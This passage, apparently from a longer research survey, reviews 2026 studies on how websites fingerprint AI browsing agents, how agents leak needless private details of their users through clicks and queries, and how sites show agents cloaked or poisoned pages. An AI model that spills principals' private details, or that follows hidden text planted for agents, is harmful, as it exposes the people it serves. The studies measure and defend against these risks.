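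In *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) tested whether traffic also reveals who is browsing. They gave an AI-driven browser 15 personalities, such as a shopper who compares prices, and sent it to ten popular sites. From 1,000 consecutive packets, a classifier correctly chose one of the personalities or "none of these" about 84% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The classifier recognised styles the researchers had scripted, not individual people. It did not need domain names, so hiding them would not have stopped it.

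### How an agent types

The site itself can observe much more. If the agent uses a browser, the site can read the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores, and record every click and key press.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site, 1,000 times each. They compared the agents with 56 students doing the same tasks. Browser details alone gave a score of 0.82 out of 1 for telling the agents and students apart, because some agents had identical browsers. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave a score of 0.999.

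| Who is typing | What gives them away |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | pastes with Ctrl+V even when its browser claims to run on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V |
| Claude for Chrome | normally fills in a field without pressing any keys |
| Manus | presses Delete before it starts to fill in a field |
| Skyvern | in a long text, types only the last 20 characters key by key |
| Students | type more slowly and less evenly, and move the mouse continuously between clicks |

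*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from six agents with 30 runs each. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had such similar connections and headers that a classifier using either type of data never identified Gemini correctly. With mouse and keyboard data, it identified every agent.

Both experiments made recognising agents easier than it would be on a real site, because the classifiers had been trained on every agent in the test and visitors did a few set tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task that was not in its training data, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details brought it back above 0.93. Kang and colleagues did not test newer versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

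These methods identify the software rather than the principal, but identifying the software can still undo some of what a credential hides. In the calculation above, an agent that withholds its operator has 20 times as many agents to hide among. It loses that advantage if the site can recognise the operator's software from the way it fills in a form. The hotel search API has less evidence to use, because an agent that calls an API directly has no mouse or keyboard. The API can still examine the agent's headers, timing and connection settings.

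### Details that nobody asked for

An agent can also tell a service too much in the request itself. Flanagan gives the example of a flight search constrained by a medical condition. If the search mentions the condition, the service learns of it even when the credential hides the traveller's name.

In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents for needless disclosures on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The tasks included personal details, some useful and some not. For example, a customer's diabetes is relevant to a search for glucose test strips, but her divorce is not. The researchers ran 180 tasks with every combination of two agent programs and three older OpenAI models, 1,080 runs in all, and used a language model to check each step.

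Every combination tested leaked needless details. Earlier tests of data minimisation, such as AgentDAM in 2025, counted only what agents typed, but an agent can also reveal a divorce by clicking on a product labelled "Divorce Party". With GPT-4o and the program Browser Use on Amazon, clicks and similar actions openly disclosed needless details 905 times, and typed text 182 times. Roh and colleagues conclude that actions leak about five times as much as text. But on eBay the same program and model leaked more through text (58 times) than through actions (28 times), so the ratio does not hold for every site.

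Queries that are harmless individually can also reveal private information when combined. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with access to the private files of a grocer, Lee's Market. The agent searches the web twice for the grocer's online growth in 2020, then asks in which year Instagram's share of some content was 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that the grocer's online growth was 15%.

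The researchers built 1,001 tasks of this kind and used a language model as an observer that saw only the agent's web queries. With a small open model as the agent, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the agent only to succeed raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose to 51.8%, partly because the agent made more searches. Training it for privacy as well gave 58.1% success and 6.5% leakage. The absolute figures depend on the observer. On a sample of 100 tasks, a stronger model found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs, compared with 7.3% for the original observer.

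### What sites show to agents they recognise

Being recognised as an agent is a disadvantage even if the site never learns who the principal is. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most popular sites. They fetched each page both as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the names of various bots, changing nothing else.

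A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown bot, so most of the refusals were a response to the name. But Anthropic's own fetcher, which sites can verify by its address, got 77% of a sample of pages that had refused an unverified visitor using its name, so most of those refusals did not extend to the real agent. An honest agent from a small operator is at the greatest disadvantage, since it has no well-known address and may gain access by pretending to be Chrome. Signed requests would help such an operator if sites accept its signature.

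Sites altered their pages much less often than they refused requests, and the changes often had nothing to do with AI. The unknown bot received altered pages from 2.9% of sites, compared with 3.2% to 4.6% for the named AI bots. Chen and colleagues checked suspicious text by hand and found four sites where browsers did not receive text addressed to AI systems. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and one had a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave agents a page containing copy sponsored by a bank. The paper does not name the publisher, but it cites a report that identifies it as *Time*.

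So far, hostile pages for agents have mainly been shown to be possible. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could recognise an agent by traces of its automation software and serve it a poisoned page that no person would see. None of the four sites did this, but Chen and colleagues could not test most companies' verified agents, so they would have missed pages reserved for those agents.

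There is even less evidence on whether sites raise prices when they know a buyer's limit. Chen and colleagues did not test for this. Their visitors had no spending limits, and their method compares text, so it can miss a changed price. Tern could look for such pricing by requesting the same room with and without disclosing the limit.

### Defences and their costs

**Relays.** A VPN hides the agent's destinations from the internet provider and its address from the sites, but the VPN company can then see what the provider would have seen. Two relays run by different companies avoid this, because the first knows only the customer and the second knows only the site. Each relay adds delay, however. Jeong and colleagues call such network-level protection the only robust safeguard, though they didn't test it. Song and colleagues' results suggest that it is incomplete, because the sizes and timing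 of packets remain visible. The agent could hide these by sending packets of equal size at a steady rate, but this would mean transmitting a lot of useless data.

If Tern sends every customer's requests from the same few IP addresses, a site can't use the address to single out Inês. But as with VPNs, one customer's abuse can get a shared address blocked for everyone.

Jeong and colleagues had the agent carry out invented research tasks, or decoys, alongside the real one. One decoy lowered the attacker's score for guessing the purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. With five decoys, the agent does about six times the work for a modest gain in privacy.

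**Visiting fewer sites** worked better in the same study. When the agent visited a tenth of the usual domains, about seven per question, the attacker's score fell to 0.61, while a language model's rating of the finished report barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54. With only 2% of the domains, the attacker's score fell to 0.35, but the report's rating also dropped, to 7.65.

Changing the details a browser reports can make an agent easier to identify. The agent Skyvern reported the same screen size and a New York time zone on both the researchers' Mac and their Linux computer, which made it easy to distinguish from other agents on the same Mac. An agent blends in better if it uses an unmodified browser that many other operators also use. Imitating human typing might hide an agent for longer, but sites would then have good reason to treat it as a bot in disguise.

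An agent can reveal less by sending coarser values. For example, it can ask for rooms under €200 instead of under €147 and discard the ones that are too expensive itself, though it then has to process more results. As with range proofs, all agents should use the same bands.

Removing needless details before the agent saw the task was the most effective safeguard in Roh and colleagues' tests, and it also raised the agent's success rate by up to 17.9 percentage points. When the researchers instead told the agent to be careful with irrelevant information, the rate of needless disclosures rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small test with 13 invented customers, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to those details.

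Removing details that the agent does need makes it succeed less often. When Gurung and colleagues deleted every name from the privacy-trained agent's queries, leakage fell from 6.5% to 1.1%, but success fell from 58.1% to 52.6%. A filter also has to account for which service will receive the query. If Inês had diabetes, a pharmacy's site would need that information to find her test strips, but the hotel would not need it to find her a room.
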